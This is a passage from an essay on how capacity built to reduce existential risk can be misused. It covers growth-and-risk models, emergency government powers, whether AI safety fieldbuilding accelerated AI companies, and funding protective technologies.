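Capacity that lasts can still do harm, because whoever controls it can use it for other purposes. Economic growth, the broadest example, pays for hospitals and safety research but also for weapons and dangerous technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth usually makes long-term survival more likely, even if it raises the risk at first. In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. Let X be total risk, found by multiplying the yearly risk at each level by the time spent there and adding up the results. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

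S = e^(−X)

Suppose the most dangerous stretch of technology carries a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe. If it takes 40 years to get through, it adds 0.2 to X, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast, it takes 20 years and the chance falls to about 10%.

This works only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for X to be finite. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed of growth, but it will also happen if growth stops at a level with some permanent risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear stand-offs again.

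Their second model gives a reason to expect risk to fall. People can consume everything that technology allows, or give up some of it for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Let A be the level of technology, x the share of possible consumption that people actually take, and k a constant. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here α and β measure how strongly risk responds to technology and to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive and that β is larger than both α and 1. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology while keeping consumption the same halves the risk, because A doubles and x halves.

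Richer people should be more willing to make this trade, because an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Let γ measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls, as it did for charitable spending in Trammell's formula. If γ is above 1, the best policy lets the yearly risk rise while people are poor, then pushes it down fast enough for long-term survival to be possible. If γ is 1 or lower, risk doesn't fall fast enough and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. The planner doesn't need any special concern for the distant future to choose this policy.

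In one simulation, the yearly risk is now about 0.1% and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years through faster growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so the benefit of faster growth may be modest. Some of the simulation's inputs were chosen for clarity, which makes it an illustration rather than a forecast. If the jump also raised the risk from AI by about one percentage point because people had less time to prepare, the benefit would be gone.

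### When faster growth is dangerous

The second model assumes that governments choose the best safety policy. Thorstad (2022) doubts this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Much of his criticism concerns Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, which treated consumption as the source of risk. The newer model uses technology instead, but his point about policy still applies. A country with 5% of the world's people receives only about a twentieth of the benefit when it prevents a global catastrophe, so it has a reason to spend too little and hope that others will pay.

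The results also assume that growth speeds up everything that affects risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which laws and safety practices improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Faster technological progress then outpaces these improvements, and the chance of long-term survival falls from positive to zero.

Greaves and Tarsney, who were unsure whether growth raises or lowers existential risk, called the 2020 version inconclusive because it considers only one factor. The danger from AI, for example, may also depend on the values of the governments and companies that are dominant when general AI first arrives. If those values tend to improve over time, faster growth would bring general AI sooner, when the dominant governments and companies have worse values.

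Transition risks, such as the arrival of transformative AI, may respond differently to faster growth. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each stage but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. If safety policy doesn't change, total risk stays the same when ζ is 1, rises by 41% when ζ is 1.5, and falls by 29% when ζ is 0.5. Good policy can make faster development safer, especially when one measure protects against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does.

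The argument for growth is therefore strongest for long-lasting dangers such as nuclear weapons and weakest for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that slowing all technology can be dangerous, but this is a poor reason to fund growth as protection against AI. They also say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies.

### Stronger governments

Political power has the same problem. A government that can close borders, track infections and command factories can respond well to an epidemic, but it can also use these powers for other things. Singapore's government told residents in 2020 that it would use data from its contact-tracing app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could also use the data, and had done so in a murder case.

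Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a more extreme example. Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of trying above all to avoid an existential catastrophe. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government could eliminate that risk, but it would make authoritarian control permanent and lower the value of the whole future by 5%.

Let V be the value of the future without either problem. Keeping the present system gives an expected value of 0.99V, while the world government gives 0.95V. The rule favours the world government, although its expected value is lower. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

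The result depends on how likely the control is to last. If it has only a one in five chance of becoming permanent, and otherwise does little harm, the expected loss is 1% and the two options are equally good. But a temporary government may find ways to stay. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a dictator uses ten years in power to secure another 20, and then obtains AI that can enforce the regime indefinitely.

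Forethought suggests that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and emergency powers could work the same way. Expiry dates protect against misuse, but they also make capacity more likely to decay. California's stockpile lapsed because legislators could stop paying for it. It makes sense to give masks and laboratories long-term funding, and to make exceptional powers expire unless a legislature votes to keep them.

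### Whether the safety field helped AI developers

Critics say that people who wanted to make AI safe helped create the companies now racing to build it. Salon (2024) makes this charge against Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who fears that the race could soon lead to human extinction. He invested early in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders meet their first funder, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company.

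One reader commenting on Bergal's article argued that if these three companies count as results of building capacity against existential risk, that effort has probably done far more harm than good. The charge is more serious now that Anthropic's rapid progress has led forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits broadly too. People now look to the safety movement for help in understanding AI partly because it has worried about the problem for so long. Bergal agreed and thought that without the movement people would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less useful time to prepare. She also expects new safety programmes to speed up AI much less than early ones may have, because so many other people now invest in AI. She funds such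 programmes at Coefficient Giving, so she isn't a neutral judge.

There is better evidence about trainees than about founders. Richards reports a 2024 survey of 72 former fellows of the MATS training programme, in which 78% were working on alignment or closely related research and one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. But only 46% of those eligible replied, and people who had left safety work may have been less likely to reply. Someone from MATS later said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one in a job that advances AI. If about 80% of the programme's 446 fellows work in safety or security, as *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports, about 45 would be in jobs that advance AI at that ratio.

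The effect of those 45 depends on how many people already do each kind of work. Another reader of Bergal's article imagined 10,000 people making AI more capable and 1,000 making it safe. A programme that added 500 people to each group would increase safety work by 50% and capabilities work by 5%. The person from MATS thought that one new safety researcher might make up for as many as 100 new people working on capabilities. If that is roughly right, a ratio of eight to one is very good.

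It is sometimes hard to say whether a job counts as safety work or as work that advances AI. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* mentions one former fellow on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model, and another who worked on both alignment and pretraining. Another reader objected that research on controlling today's models may also help companies build stronger ones before anyone knows how to control those. If so, some of the people counted as working on safety are also speeding up AI.

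The figures are good evidence against the claim that training programmes mainly supply AI developers with staff. They are not good evidence against the charge about the companies' founders, because a few unusual people can have more influence than hundreds of ordinary graduates. That charge depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the founders and whether anyone would have used the extra time well, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

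### Favouring protection over danger

The usual remedy is to build capacity that helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone cause harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Air filters are an even clearer example because an attacker has little use for them.

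Habryka proposed a rough test for programmes that train people for work on AI. He favours those that put people in positions where they are rewarded for helping others understand the situation accurately, and expects harm from those that mostly send people where they are rewarded for building stronger AI or gaining personal power. The test is useful because it takes into account what people will be paid and promoted for, as well as what they intend when they start. But it may be too strict about safety staff inside AI companies, who can study models that outsiders can't.

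Even a protective technology can raise the total risk. A system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth, and Thorstad notes that Ord and others oppose developing such systems for this reason. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century. Even if the system removed all of that risk, a one in 10,000 chance that someone would use it to cause such a catastrophe would cancel the benefit. Telescopes that look for asteroids are safer because they can't change an asteroid's path.

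Warnings can backfire too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that some critics think the field sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential. Someone who wrote about superintelligence in 2005 as a warning could hardly have foreseen that some readers would want to build it.

A small error in estimating the chance of harm can reverse the conclusion about whether a programme is worth funding. Suppose a programme has an 80% chance of cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.3. On average it cuts the risk by 0.02 points. If the chance of harm is really 25%, the average benefit is zero, and few funders can tell 20% from 25% before a programme starts. They can begin with a small grant, check after a year or two where the people and money have gone, and pay for more only if most have gone to protective work. Testing in stages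 is much harder with a new government power or a published discovery, which funders can't take back, so those need a larger expected benefit from the start.
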